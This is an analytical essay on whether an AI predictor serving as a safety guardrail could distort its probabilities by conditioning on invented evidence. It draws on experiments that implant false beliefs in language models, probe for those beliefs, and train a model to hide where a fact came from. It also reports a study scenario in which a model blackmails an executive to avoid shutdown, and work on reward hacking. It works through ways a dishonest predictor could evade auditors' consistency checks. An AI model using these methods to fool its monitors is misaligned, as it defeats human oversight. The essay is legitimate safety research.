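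A blatant error could also appear in one setting and not in another. Haiku used the cubic law to solve the physics problem, but when Wang and colleagues showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse square law. A predictor that answered from one distribution would not switch like this. Wang and colleagues found that scores on this side-by-side test fell steadily as the false facts became less plausible.

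Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability that the untrained model gave to each false fact. On most of their measures, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts in how strongly the trained model believed them. Conditioning would produce a similar pattern. If the documents multiplied the odds of every fact by 1,000, a claim with a prior probability of 10% would rise to 99%, but one with a prior probability of one in a million would rise only to 0.1%.

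The invented bridge inspection is like the plausible false facts. A predictor that needs invented evidence for a guardrail would have little need for anything as far-fetched as cubic gravity, so an auditor can take only limited reassurance from the fact that blatantly false beliefs did not hold up.

Slocum and colleagues found that none of four ways of extending a model's reasoning consistently reduced its belief in false facts it had been trained to accept. They implanted six such facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before it answers, and encouraged it to look for contradictions using up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one response it acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice for baking cakes but still settled on 450°F. They suggest that current training gives models little reason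 to question what they believe, which future training might change.

However, the models did not treat the documents as evidence the way a careful reader would. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in blatant errors but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible facts, even though the models easily recognised such documents as false when asked about them directly. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions instead of fictional ones made no difference either. The models' behaviour therefore only partly resembles conditioning, because a reader who conditioned on the notice would give the documents almost no weight. The Scientist AI design is meant to avoid this weakness by recording most text as claims that somebody made.

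Across open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the false claims stayed level or increased with size, and Slocum and colleagues got especially strong results with GPT-4.1. More capable models have since replaced all of these, and they may be more or less resistant.

### What internal probes detected

Answers alone cannot show whether a model still represents the truth internally, so Slocum and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. They trained a standard probe to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. For most facts, the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original truth as false. This happened with both prompting and SDF, and blatantly false claims were again the main exception.

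A stricter test used probes that had already seen implanted facts. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it.

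Detecting a false fact this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it. When Slocum and colleagues examined what one of these probes responded to, they found features linked to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text seemed. Their invented documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have responded to their style.

An auditor would also struggle to build the stricter probe, because training it requires known examples of false facts implanted in the same model. The standard probe doesn't need such examples, but it failed on most of the implanted facts.

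Sutradhar and Roger used a different readout, the Jacobian lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into a ranked list of words. Just after the model read a statement, they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". In the original Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.534 for false statements and 0.007 for true ones. In a model trained on documents about one false fact, the average was 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for false facts implanted in other models.

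The original model registered the false statement as false when the statement appeared only in a prompt, but training largely removed that signal. The standard probes gave a different result for prompting in the larger Llama model. The two experiments used different models, prompts and readouts, and any of these differences might explain the disagreement. If a predictor kept an honest estimate of 30% internally while reporting 2%, a readout of this kind might detect the conflict, but if training had replaced the 30%, there might be no conflict to detect.

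### Changes in unrelated answers

SDF also affected answers that exact conditioning would leave unchanged. In one test, Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had shown excellent results and won unanimous approval. The model brought up the drug when a user asked what to consider in a career in healthcare policy.

The researchers reduced these intrusions by adding ordinary web pages to the training data and starting every invented document with a special marker. Training used the marker as context but didn't teach the models to produce it, so they learned to mention the subject mainly after the marker. The trained models kept the false belief and still mentioned the subject somewhat more than the original model did.

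To measure a less obvious side effect of training on false facts, Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether named things were real or fictional. The table gives the average probability of "real" for 24 made-up things (such as a mineral called orrenite), 24 famous fictional ones (such as Hogwarts), and the real counterparts of the made-up ones. The second row averages over 25 models, each trained on documents about a different false fact.

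| Model | Made-up things | Famous fictional things | Real counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 94.6% |
| Trained on one false fact | 34.3% | 6.3% | 96.3% |
| Trained to accept facts in the prompt | 11.6% | 0.9% | 95.8% |

Training on one false fact multiplied the odds a model gave to a made-up thing being real by about 65, though most of these things had nothing to do with the fact. By comparison, the invented inspection changes the odds of a defect by a factor of 21. Part of the change might be a sensible inference, since a model that has read thousands of confident documents about something unfamiliar has some reason to trust other unfamiliar names. But the change gives an auditor a signal that perfect conditioning would not.

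Slocum and colleagues also found that asking a model whether it held any surprising or unconventional beliefs often brought out the implanted fact. They could also identify the fact's subject by comparing the model's activations on unrelated web pages before and after training, at least when they had taken no steps to prevent intrusions. This comparison requires a copy of the model from before the training. The question worked partly because the documents had described the facts as surprising, so it may not reveal an invented bridge inspection that seems ordinary.

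*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect lies by asking a model unrelated questions, for testers who see only the model's answers. The method could detect a distortion caused by invented evidence only if the distortion also changed the predictor's answers to those questions. SDF did affect answers to unrelated questions, but this came from heavy training on documents about one subject, and a distortion with another origin might not have the same effect.

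### Conclusions about the model's own situation

Training a model on documents about itself can also change how it behaves. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts about Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in the way training scores its work (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). The texts discussed this behaviour but contained no examples of it. The models then exploited such flaws more or less often, depending on the texts. Turning a description into behaviour takes at least one step of inference.

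Earlier documents can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a "Model Spec", a statement of how a model should behave, and then gave them identical further training. Two models could end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents had described. A prior belief similarly changes what the same evidence implies.

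Narrow training can affect distant subjects, but the effect may weaken with distance. Sutradhar and Roger cite work by Betley and colleagues on "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task made models misbehave broadly. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal and conservative conversations produced a political shift that was weaker on questions further in meaning from the training material, although it still affected a test of gender bias. A false belief that faded in this way would leave contradictions, because a question about city budgets may depend heavily on bridge defects even if the two subjects seem unrelated.

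Some beliefs about a model's situation had no clear effect. Sutradhar and Roger put a 27-billion-parameter model in charge of email at a fictional company, where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When they put the "fact" that this was a real deployment in the marked part of the prompt, the model used blackmail in 8 of 120 runs, compared with 13 of 120 without it. The model seldom suspected a test even without the fact, so the fact could do little to reduce suspicion.

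These studies measured behavior and opinions, not probabilities. They make it more plausible that a network could draw wide-ranging conclusions from one implanted idea, but they cannot show that those conclusions would be consistent with one another.

### Keeping honest answers alongside false ones

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose a false belief and trained it into the whole model. A predictor that distorts its answers would instead keep its honest distribution and use the false one when that served a purpose. The cubic gravity example shows that the truth can remain available after SDF, but which law the model used depended on the wording of the question.

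Wang and colleagues found another case of a model acting on a claim it could recognise as false. They implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it, and instructed the model to hide security flaws in users' code. When shown the true and false versions side by side, the model almost always recognised the claim as false, but it still sometimes added such comments to its code. It used a false belief to pursue a goal, but the researchers had supplied both, and it was not using the belief to mislead anyone about the facts.

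Sutradhar and Roger's main experiment comes closer to a predictor with two sets of answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on invented documents about many false facts, placing each fact in a tag in the prompt before its document. On simple questions about tagged facts from outside the training set, the model adopted the tagged fact 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had learned to answer from whatever statement the tag contained.

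A version of the model trained only on the documents gave false answers about as often without the tag as with it. To prevent this, the researchers added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, and trained the model to answer them as the original did. They also chose a low learning rate, because faster training made the false beliefs appear without the tag. With these precautions, when the tag was absent, the model believed the false facts only as much as the original did.

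The false answers were also less stable than those from SDF. In one test, after a user objected twice to a false statement the model had endorsed, the model still held to it in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of tagged facts, but in most cases it named the prompt as its source.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained Qwen3-8B to stop naming the source. They rewarded responses that treated the fact as true and never mentioned the tag, even in the reasoning. In an early run, the share of responses that did this on new facts rose from 6% to 90%. They warn that such training could teach a model to hide a fact's source without making it believe the fact more deeply. For a guardrail, hiding the source would be enough to make the written reasoning misleading.

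Slocum and colleagues achieved a similar separation with a plain instruction. They trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt stated that certain facts were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer expressed the false beliefs.

In both experiments the switch is in the prompt, so anyone who reads the full input can see it, and the experimenters decide when to use it. A predictor that invented its own evidence would have to produce an equivalent switch inside the network and keep it the same across separate queries. It would also have to choose the false fact itself, whereas these models only used facts they were given.

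## Which distortions cannot be produced this way?

No evidence could produce an incoherent set of answers. By the theorem of Diaconis and Zabell, conditioning the honest distribution on some piece of evidence could produce almost any coherent set, except for a few that fail the theorem's condition. The theorem lets us construct E to match a finished distortion, but the predictor in the example has to choose one E before anyone asks a question, and a second inspection of one bridge has little to do with most of the things people might ask.

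### What the honest distribution already rules out

Conditioning only removes or rescales weight, so a world with zero weight before the update still has zero weight afterwards. If the predictor gives probability 1 to the bridge being steel, no invented observation can make it report even a 1% chance that the bridge is concrete. A claim with probability 1 also keeps that probability, because its negation stays at zero. Huttegger describes this as a simple form of the reflection principle, in which anything that could have a positive probability tomorrow must already have one today.

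The condition is stricter when there are infinitely many worlds. Suppose the honest probability P of n cracks in a bridge is (1/2)^(n+1), which gives an average of one crack, and the distorted probability Q is (1/4)(3/4)^n, which gives an average of three. Every number of cracks was already possible under P, but the ratio of Q to P is (1/2)(3/2)^n, which grows without limit, so no value of M is large enough and no evidence could produce the change. Going from an average of three to an average of one, the ratio is 2(2/3)^n, which never exceeds 2, so evidence with a probability of 50% would be enough. In this example, conditioning can understate the chance of very many cracks but can't exaggerate it in the same way. This doesn't help with a guardrail, where the main concern is a predictor that understates severe outcomes.

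Mathematical truths that the predictor has recognised are also certain, and some of them concern the honest distribution itself. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2026 design that a claim such as "the honest probability of a defect is below 5%" has a definite answer once the prior and the data are fixed. In the bridge example the honest probability is 30%, so the claim is false and P gives it a probability of zero, which conditioning on the invented inspection can't raise. A predictor that had worked this out, and distorted its answers only by conditioning, would report a 2% chance of a defect but still agree that its real evidence supports 30%, so an auditor could find the discrepancy by asking about both.

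In practice the predictor may not have worked it out, because the exact honest distribution is too hard to compute. Bengio and colleagues expect it to give such claims a probability between 0 and 1 that reflects its limited computing power. The invented inspection could then change the answer. Bridges that pass inspections also tend to have reassuring records, so a pass is some reason to think the real evidence was favourable.

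### When the invention contradicts the question

If a user says that the second inspection failed the bridge and asks about a defect, a predictor that always conditions on a pass has no defined answer. The same is true if an auditor states that no second inspection took place. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare this with the logical principle that anything follows from a contradiction, and remark that any probability could then appear valid.

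A trained network would still return an ordinary-looking probability, because the 2026 design keeps its outputs strictly between 0 and 1 to make training easier. But conditioning on E would not have determined that probability.

Probability theory can avoid some of these gaps by treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. *Knowledge Integration for Conditional Probability Assessments* (2013) describes a version that excludes the impossible event from the allowed conditions. Such a theory can give meaning to a condition that has probability zero but could still happen. It can't help here, because a bridge can't both pass and fail the same inspection.

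The contradiction could also expose the predictor. The 2025 proposal would have a guardrail reject questions whose premises are impossible, or so improbable that small numerical errors could matter. The honest chance of a failed inspection is 40%, so the guardrail should accept a question that assumes one. But if it used the distorted predictor to check the premise, it would get a probability of zero and reject the question.

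### Sums that have to come out right

Whatever evidence it invents, a predictor can't make "the bridge has a serious defect" more probable than "the bridge has a defect of some kind", because every serious defect is a defect. This restricts the predictor when an auditor already knows one of the figures. If it has to keep the chance of a serious defect at 30% to match the auditor's records, it can't report less than 30% for defects of any kind.

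When exactly one of several causes must be true, the predictor's probabilities for them must also add up to 100%. Suppose a crack was caused by exactly one of corrosion, overloading or a bad weld, and the honest probability of each is one third. The predictor can't report 20% for all three, because they would add up to only 60%. If it lowers two of them to 20%, the third must rise to 60%.

Suppose exactly one of three equally likely outcomes must occur. An overconfident forecaster who squared all odds would give each outcome 20%, because odds of 1 to 2 would become 1 to 4, and the total would be only 60%. Conditioning on an invented observation keeps a predictor's answers coherent, so it cannot make the predictor overconfident on every question. It cannot make the predictor cautious on every question either. The formula that Zhu and Griffiths discussed, 0.9θ + 0.05, would turn each probability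 of one third into 35%, for a total of 105%.

The conflict is less obvious when the claims are unrelated. Suppose two unrelated bridges each have a 30% chance of a defect. Squaring the odds gives 15.5% for each, and an invented observation about each bridge could produce these answers. But the honest chance that both bridges are sound is 0.70 × 0.70, or 49%. Squaring those odds gives 48%, while the two distorted answers imply 0.845 × 0.845, or 71%. An auditor who finds the same overconfidence in every kind of question, including combinations like this one, can conclude that a single invented observation doesn't explain all of it.

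### Which questions a known fact protects

If engineers open the bridge and find a defect, the invented inspection no longer affects the prediction about the scanner, and the predictor gives the honest 90% chance of an anomaly. The same holds for any claim that the defect screens off from the invented evidence. Evidence that only suggests a defect, such as an anomaly, is not enough to remove the distortion.

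A small causal diagram shows which questions this protects. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

```
heavy road salt  →  defect  →  scan anomaly
                    defect  →  second inspection passes (E)
                    defect  →  traffic restriction  ←  tight city budget
```

In the new figures, the road has a 40% chance of being heavily salted. The chance of a defect is 60% with heavy salting and 10% without, which gives the usual 30% overall. The budget has a 50% chance of being tight. If there is a defect, the city restricts traffic 90% of the time when the budget is tight and 70% when it isn't. If there is no defect, those rates are 15% and 5%.

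| Question | What the user says is true | Honest answer | With the invented pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the scan show an anomaly? | Nothing | 34% | 11.6% |
| Will the scan show an anomaly? | There is a defect | 90% | 90% |
| Was the road heavily salted? | Nothing | 40% | 24% |
| Was the road heavily salted? | There is a defect | 80% | 80% |
| Is the budget tight? | Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Is the budget tight? | The city has restricted traffic | 60% | 72% |
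| Is the budget tight? | There is a restriction and a defect | 56% | 56% |

The invented evidence distorts the predictor's estimates of the defect's causes as well as its effects, so the predictor also understates the chance of heavy salting. Its estimate of the budget is unaffected at first, because the budget has no connection with the defect. That changes once the user mentions a restriction, which either a defect or a tight budget could help to explain. The distorted predictor has nearly ruled out a defect, so it overstates the chance that the budget is tight. An auditor who wants a question that the invented evidence can't affect therefore has to consider the context too.

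The list also depends on what the predictor has invented. A made-up report about the scanner's accuracy would change the answer about an anomaly even on a bridge with a known defect.

### Questions about interventions

An intervention sets something from outside, regardless of its usual causes. In the diagram, it removes the arrows leading into whatever it sets. Suppose engineers replace the bridge's worn parts, so that it certainly has no defects. The chance of a traffic restriction is then 10% with or without the invented pass, because the pass was evidence only about whether the bridge had defects, and the repair has settled that.

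Suppose a vandal rigs the scanner to display an anomaly. The display no longer depends on the state of the bridge, so the honest chance of a defect stays at 30%. The distorted chance stays at 2%, because the invented evidence keeps its full effect.

Invented evidence can distort even the answer to a question about an intervention on another bridge if the predictor is unsure which causal theory is right. Suppose it gives equal probability to two theories. In one, salt causes defects and the figures in the diagram are right. In the other, salt is harmless and the chance of a defect is 30% however much is used. If the city decided to salt a second bridge heavily, the predictor's honest estimate of the chance of a defect there would be the average of 60% under the first theory and 30% under the second, or 45%.

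The predictor now invents a pass for the first bridge, which it knows the city salted heavily. A pass has a probability of 36% if salt causes defects and 60% if it doesn't, so the probability that salt is harmless rises from 50% to 62.5%. The answer about the second bridge falls from 45% to 41%, even though the predictor invented nothing about that bridge. Invented passes for 10 heavily salted bridges would lower it to 30%. If the predictor had been certain of either theory, the answer would not have changed.

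In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event, so that the predictor can use what it has learned from the data. Invented evidence that changes the predictor's beliefs about a mechanism could therefore affect its forecasts of many other events.

The design also treats the release of an answer as an intervention, so the predictor can't treat its own low answer as evidence that the answer is right. If the predictor observed that an honest predictor had reported 2%, it would have a reason to think that the bridge was sound. Supposing instead that somebody sets the reported figure to 2% may change its beliefs about what the city will do next, but not about the bridge's past.

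Interventions also affect what a dishonest predictor has to invent to get past the guardrail. In the 2026 design, the guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with withholding it. Suppose releasing an answer would lead the city to let heavy lorries cross the bridge, and the harm is a collapse. If the bridge has a defect, the chance of a collapse is 20% if the lorries cross and 1% if they stay off. Without a defect, it is 0.1% either way.

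| | Collapse if lorries cross | Collapse if they stay off | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest predictor | 6.07% | 0.37% | 2.86 |
| Odds of collapse divided by 21 in every context | 0.31% | 0.018% | 2.86 |
| Invented inspection | 0.50% | 0.12% | 1.44 |

Dividing the odds of a collapse by 21 makes the danger look much smaller but leaves the comparison unchanged, because both sides are divided by the same number. The invented inspection does reduce the increase, since the lorries are dangerous mainly when there is a defect. With a limit of 2, the guardrail would withhold the answer in the first two cases and release it in the third. To eliminate the increase, the predictor would need to invent evidence that the lorries' weight makes no difference, such as a successful load test.

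### Evidence that keeps arriving

The invented inspection changes the answer less as real evidence accumulates, as the answers after two and three anomalies showed. If the context supports a 99% chance of a defect, the distorted answer is 82.5%. If it supports 99.99%, the distorted answer is 99.8%. Each scan anomaly multiplies the odds of a defect by 9, so the invented pass cancels about 1.4 anomalies, however many there are.

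The distortion shrinks in percentage points, but the odds remain wrong by a factor of 21. At 99.99%, the honest chance that the bridge is sound is 0.01%, and the predictor reports 0.21%. A guardrail may also act long before the evidence becomes overwhelming. If it relies on the distorted predictor and blocks actions with more than a 5% chance of harm, it won't block one until the honest chance exceeds 52.5%. With a threshold of 1%, the honest chance has to exceed 17.5%. The evidence will eventually outweigh the invention, but the action may already have gone ahead by then. There may also be little evidence to accumulate about a harm that has never happened before.

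The predictor can delay this further by inventing evidence about the scanner. Suppose it keeps the invented pass and also becomes 99% sure that the scanner shows anomalies at random, half of the time, on every bridge. Anomalies are then weak evidence about this bridge. A long run of them will eventually suggest that the scanner works after all, because a working scanner shows an anomaly 90% of the time if there is a defect. But the predictor would need 15 anomalies in a row to report a defect as more likely than not, compared with two if it had invented only the pass.

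If the predictor became completely certain that the scanner was random, no number of anomalies would change its answer. It could also invent an observation with a likelihood ratio of zero, which rules out a defect. No other evidence could outweigh that observation, but the formula would give no answer if someone opened the bridge and found the defect. An invented observation with a nonzero likelihood ratio avoids this problem, but real evidence about the defect can outweigh it.

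### Two people asking about one bridge

Suppose the predictor gives a 2% chance of a defect when the city asks and an 80% chance when an insurer asks. One invented inspection can't produce both answers, because it would lead to the same answer for both askers. The predictor can stay coherent only if it treats the asker as part of the context, and its answers then make the asker's identity look like evidence about the bridge. The odds of a defect are 1 to 49 when the city asks and 4 to 1 when the insurer asks, so changing the asker from the city to the insurer multiplies the odds by 196.

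Huttegger proves that conditioning can account for several possible changes together only if they satisfy the reflection principle, which requires the original probabilities to be a weighted average of the new ones. The bridge example meets this requirement, since 64% × 2% + 36% × 80% is about 30%, the original probability. The predictor could therefore treat "the city asks" and "the insurer asks" as the two possible observations, with probabilities of 64% and 36%.

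The predictor's answers would then imply that the insurer asks about 96% of defective bridges and only 10% of sound ones. Records of who asked about which bridge could easily contradict this.

Reassuring both of them would be harder still. If the predictor told the city 2% and the insurer 10%, no weighted average of the two could equal its overall estimate of 30%. It would have to lower that estimate too, or suppose that some third party might also ask, and that it would give that party a figure above 30%.

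Huttegger extends the result to two people who each have a range of possible probabilities. If both started from the same prior, it must be a weighted average of the first person's possible probabilities and also of the second's. If the predictor's answers to the city always fell between 2% and 25%, and its answers to the insurer always fell between 40% and 90%, no common prior could explain both sets. An auditor would need answers from many contexts to establish that they stay within these ranges.

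Developers can make such distortions harder to produce by leaving the asker's identity out of the question. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving out references to the AI itself, to make it harder for a hidden agent to work out its situation. A stateless predictor has to give the city and the insurer the same answer if their questions are identical, although differences in wording might still reveal who is asking. An auditor could also name a randomly chosen asker in each question and check whether the answer changes, as in the earlier test with random guardrail thresholds.

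### Evidence the predictor can express

The predictor can use a named invention only if it has a statement for it. In the 2026 design, every statement must be true or false. Bengio and colleagues say "Red is the best color" doesn't qualify, and "this bridge feels safe" presumably wouldn't either. The system can combine statements with "and", "or" and "not", but its questions have a maximum length.

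The available statements may be too strong or too weak. Suppose the target is a chance of about 20% that the bridge is defective, and the only useful statement is that the second inspection passed the bridge, which would give 2%. The predictor could weaken this by conditioning on "the inspection passed the bridge, or a certain coin landed heads, or both". A defective bridge has a 52% chance of meeting this condition and a sound one has a 92% chance, so the chance of a defect falls to 19.5%. But the same condition also distorts the predictor's answer about the coin, which has nothing to do with the bridge, by raising the chance of heads from 50% to 62.5%.

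The effect of invented evidence also depends on whether the predictor treats it as a claim or as a fact. The Scientist AI design records most documents as claims that somebody made, so an invented document would establish only that an inspector reported a pass. If inspectors report the true result 90% of the time, that report lowers the chance of a defect to 6.8%, while an actual pass would lower it to 2%. The predictor could get the full effect by treating the pass itself as true, since the design lets it consider whether a claim is true separately from whether somebody made it.

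By a rough count, short conditions can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible distortions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are at most 10¹⁰⁰ different conditions of 20 tokens. Twenty yes-or-no claims allow 1,048,576 possible worlds, and if the evidence could have any of ten likelihoods in each world, there would be 10 to the power of 1,048,576 different patterns of likelihoods. But almost all of these patterns are useless, and the useful ones may well be simpler than average.

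Soft evidence doesn't have to take the form of a statement, and a shift in the network's internal values could represent a pattern that no sentence describes. The network's size still limits which patterns it can represent. A billion weights of 16 bits each could store a separate likelihood for every world made from 20 claims, but not for each of the roughly 1.1 trillion worlds made from 40. An honest network has the same limit and also needs simpler ways to represent its information.

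### Limits on every coherent predictor

Some of these limits apply to any coherent set of answers, however it was produced. Others apply only because the predictor conditions its honest distribution on something, or because it uses the same simple piece of invented evidence for every question.

| Limit | Does it apply to every coherent predictor? | How another distortion could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
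| A serious defect can't be more probable than any defect, and exclusive causes must add up | Yes | It can't |
| Theorems that the predictor has recognised stay certain | Yes | It can't |
| Different answers to two askers make the asker look like evidence | Yes | It can't |
| Facts that the honest distribution rules out stay impossible | No | Build Q without starting from P |
| A known defect restores the honest answer about the scan | No | Change the scanner's detection rate |
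| Some questions about interventions keep their honest answers | No | Invent evidence about how the causes work |
| Real evidence outweighs the invention in the end | No | Invent a reason to distrust the evidence |
| The available statements may not give the desired shift | No | Use soft evidence |

Undefined answers don't fit neatly into either group. Any coherent predictor's answer is undefined when its reported distribution gives the context a probability of zero. For an honest predictor, this happens only with contexts it has real grounds to rule out, whereas conditioning on the invented pass makes the answer undefined for an ordinary failed inspection.

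Several ways around these limits also involve conditioning on invented evidence. The predictor could invent a faulty scanner and a successful load test as well as the second inspection, and together they would still be a single E. But each addition changes more answers, and the auditor may have independent records about scanners or load tests even if there are none about this bridge.

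## Does this weaken the argument that coordinated deception is rare and costly?

Invented evidence weakens the argument that coordinated deception is rare more than the argument that it is costly. Many wrong answers can follow from one wrong assumption, so their number is weak evidence of how unlikely they are. But the training objective still penalises any detectable departure from the honest distribution.

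### Loss bands and the bound

In the 2026 argument by Bengio and colleagues, the target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that follows from a broad starting distribution and a fixed set of data. It corresponds to P in the bridge example. A predictor's training loss is zero only if it matches the posterior on every question. Real training does not reach zero loss, so the argument has to cover the imperfect predictors that training might produce.

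The developers first choose a harmful event. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with its guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with never releasing an answer. Bengio and colleagues then sort predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same loss, and consider what fraction of each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest such fraction among networks with random weights, before any training. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make the fraction in any band. At every step of training,

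probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

For instance, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This bound holds because the overall chance is an average of the chances within the bands, weighted by how likely training is to reach each band, and none of those chances exceeds C_bad × R_shell.

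How reassuring the bound is depends on two quantities, R_shell and C_bad, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly in practice. They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. They expect C_bad to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is severe damage to a number of initially healthy users. If there are 100 users, and harming each one takes 100 turns that the guardrail wrongly judges safe, the guardrail must make 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They chose the 1% only to give a sense of scale, and state that the theorem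 does not assume independence.

An earlier version of the argument, in Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), used the game of Go. Bengio supposed that about one move in 100 is good enough to win and that a game takes about 100 moves, so a player moving at random would win with probability 10^−200. He proposed measuring agency by the number of bits needed to describe the winning policies, which is about 664 for Go. By the same measure, the chatbot example requires about 66,400 bits.

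### One belief behind 10,000 errors

The 10,000 errors need not be separate. Let G be the claim that long conversations of this kind can harm healthy users, and suppose its honest probability is 30%. If G is true, releasing a response gives a 1% chance of harm. If G is false, the chance is 0.01%, the same as if the guardrail had withheld the response. For simplicity, these figures apply to every turn.

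Now the predictor invents a clinical trial that found no harm, with a likelihood ratio of 1/21, as in the bridge example.

| | Honest predictor | With the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that G is true | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of harm if the response is released | 0.307% | 0.030% |
| Chance of harm if it is withheld | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Increase in log-odds from releasing it | 3.43 | 1.09 |

If the guardrail withholds responses that raise the log-odds of harm by 2 or more, it blocks all 10,000 turns when the predictor is honest but releases them all when the predictor conditions on the invented trial.

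A small number of predictors with a shared distortion can therefore change the result completely. Suppose that one predictor in a million makes all 10,000 errors because of such a distortion, and the others err independently 1% of the time. The fraction that makes any given error rises only from 1% to 1.0001%, and the correlation between any two errors is only about 0.0001. But the fraction that makes all 10,000 errors rises from 10^−20,000 to about one in a million. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how often predictors make all of the errors from how often they make single errors or pairs of errors.

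The predictor doesn't need a hidden goal for this. Bengio and colleagues define danger by what happens when people use the answers, so a predictor that simply misjudged G would also count as dangerous.

This objection casts doubt on the reasons for expecting R_shell and C_bad to be small. It doesn't affect the theorem, which allows for dependent errors. Other critics have raised broader doubts. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post that predates the 2026 argument, argues that the proposal neglects the consequences of success and that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. The podcast host Wiblin, introducing a 2026 interview with Bengio, mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be so technically solid in practice.

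### Which assumption does a shared cause affect?

In the mathematics of the 2026 argument, danger is rarer when there are fewer independent errors. A shared cause that reduces their number from 10,000 to one therefore makes danger rarer through that reduction, though one might expect the opposite.

Bengio and colleagues represent a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The number of dimensions, d, is roughly the number of possible questions, and m of them matter for the harm. A predictor is dangerous if at least a share v of the arrow's squared length lies in those m dimensions. In the simplest case, the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, and the fraction of dangerous predictors is at most

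exp[−(d/2) × D(m/d ‖ v)]

where D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. The table takes d as 1,000 and v as one half.

| Dimensions that matter for the harm | Upper limit on the dangerous fraction |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−80 |
| 10 | 10^−138 |
| 1 | 10^−149 |

With fewer harmful dimensions, an arrow that points at random is less likely to have half its squared length in them.

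The formula printed in the 2026 argument appears to have v and m/d in the wrong order. For one harmful dimension it gives 10^−600, but the exact probability is about 10^−152, so 10^−600 can't be an upper limit. With the order corrected, the dangerous fraction still shrinks exponentially as d grows, and the main theorem doesn't depend on this formula.

A shared cause makes errors in some directions much more likely than in others. Suppose a predictor gives 1,000 answers, and 9% of the variance of each error comes from one cause that moves all the answers together, while the other 91% is independent. The errors then spread about ten times as far along the shared direction as along any other. The chance that at least half of the squared length lies in that direction rises from 10^−152 with fully independent errors to about 0.17%, or 1 in 600. In half of those cases the predictor would overstate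 the danger instead of understating it, but the probability is no longer negligible.

Bengio and colleagues recognise this weakness. They warn that the rarity of dangerous predictors can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions in which many predictors at the same loss differ from one another. Their more detailed bound for a single loss band B has four terms:

dangerous fraction after training ≤ exp(K_B(t) + K_B^μ + ln N_H − d_B Ψ_B)

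The product d_B Ψ_B measures how rare each harmful pattern is under a neutral spread of predictors, and N_H is the number of harmful patterns. K_B^μ corrects for the difference between that spread and real networks with random weights. K_B(t) accounts for any further concentration of dangerous predictors during training. Bengio and colleagues expect d_B Ψ_B to outweigh the other terms because there are so many possible questions.

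But a network has far fewer weights than possible questions, so each weight affects many answers, and errors can't be independent across all questions. This could make Ψ_B much smaller or K_B^μ much larger. Bengio and colleagues point out that networks can start with probabilities near 50%, far from the very low estimates of harm that would be dangerous. This gives some protection early in training, but less in a low-loss band, where any predictor must already give low probabilities to many unlikely events.

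Training may also make coordinated errors more common, even if it never rewards harm. To reach a low loss, a predictor has to learn how evidence about one claim should affect its answers about others. Before it learns this, a mistake about G might change only one answer. Afterwards, the same mistake could change all 10,000 answers by amounts consistent with it. Something similar happened in the experiments with implanted beliefs, where one false fact about ovens changed a model's answers about safety rules and maintenance budgets.

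Some of this effect should be counted in R_shell instead of C_bad, because the bound compares trained predictors with random ones at the same loss, and a random network with a very low loss would also have to combine evidence well. Either way, the product of R_shell and C_bad could be far larger than we would estimate by counting separate errors.

### Can a false rationale be consistent?

The argument that a misleading rationale must break the consistency rules fails if the predictor uses the same invention at every step. A predictor that gives G a 30% chance can't consistently conclude that the chance of harm is 0.030%. But if it applies the invented trial throughout, it gives G a 2% chance, and 0.030% follows exactly.

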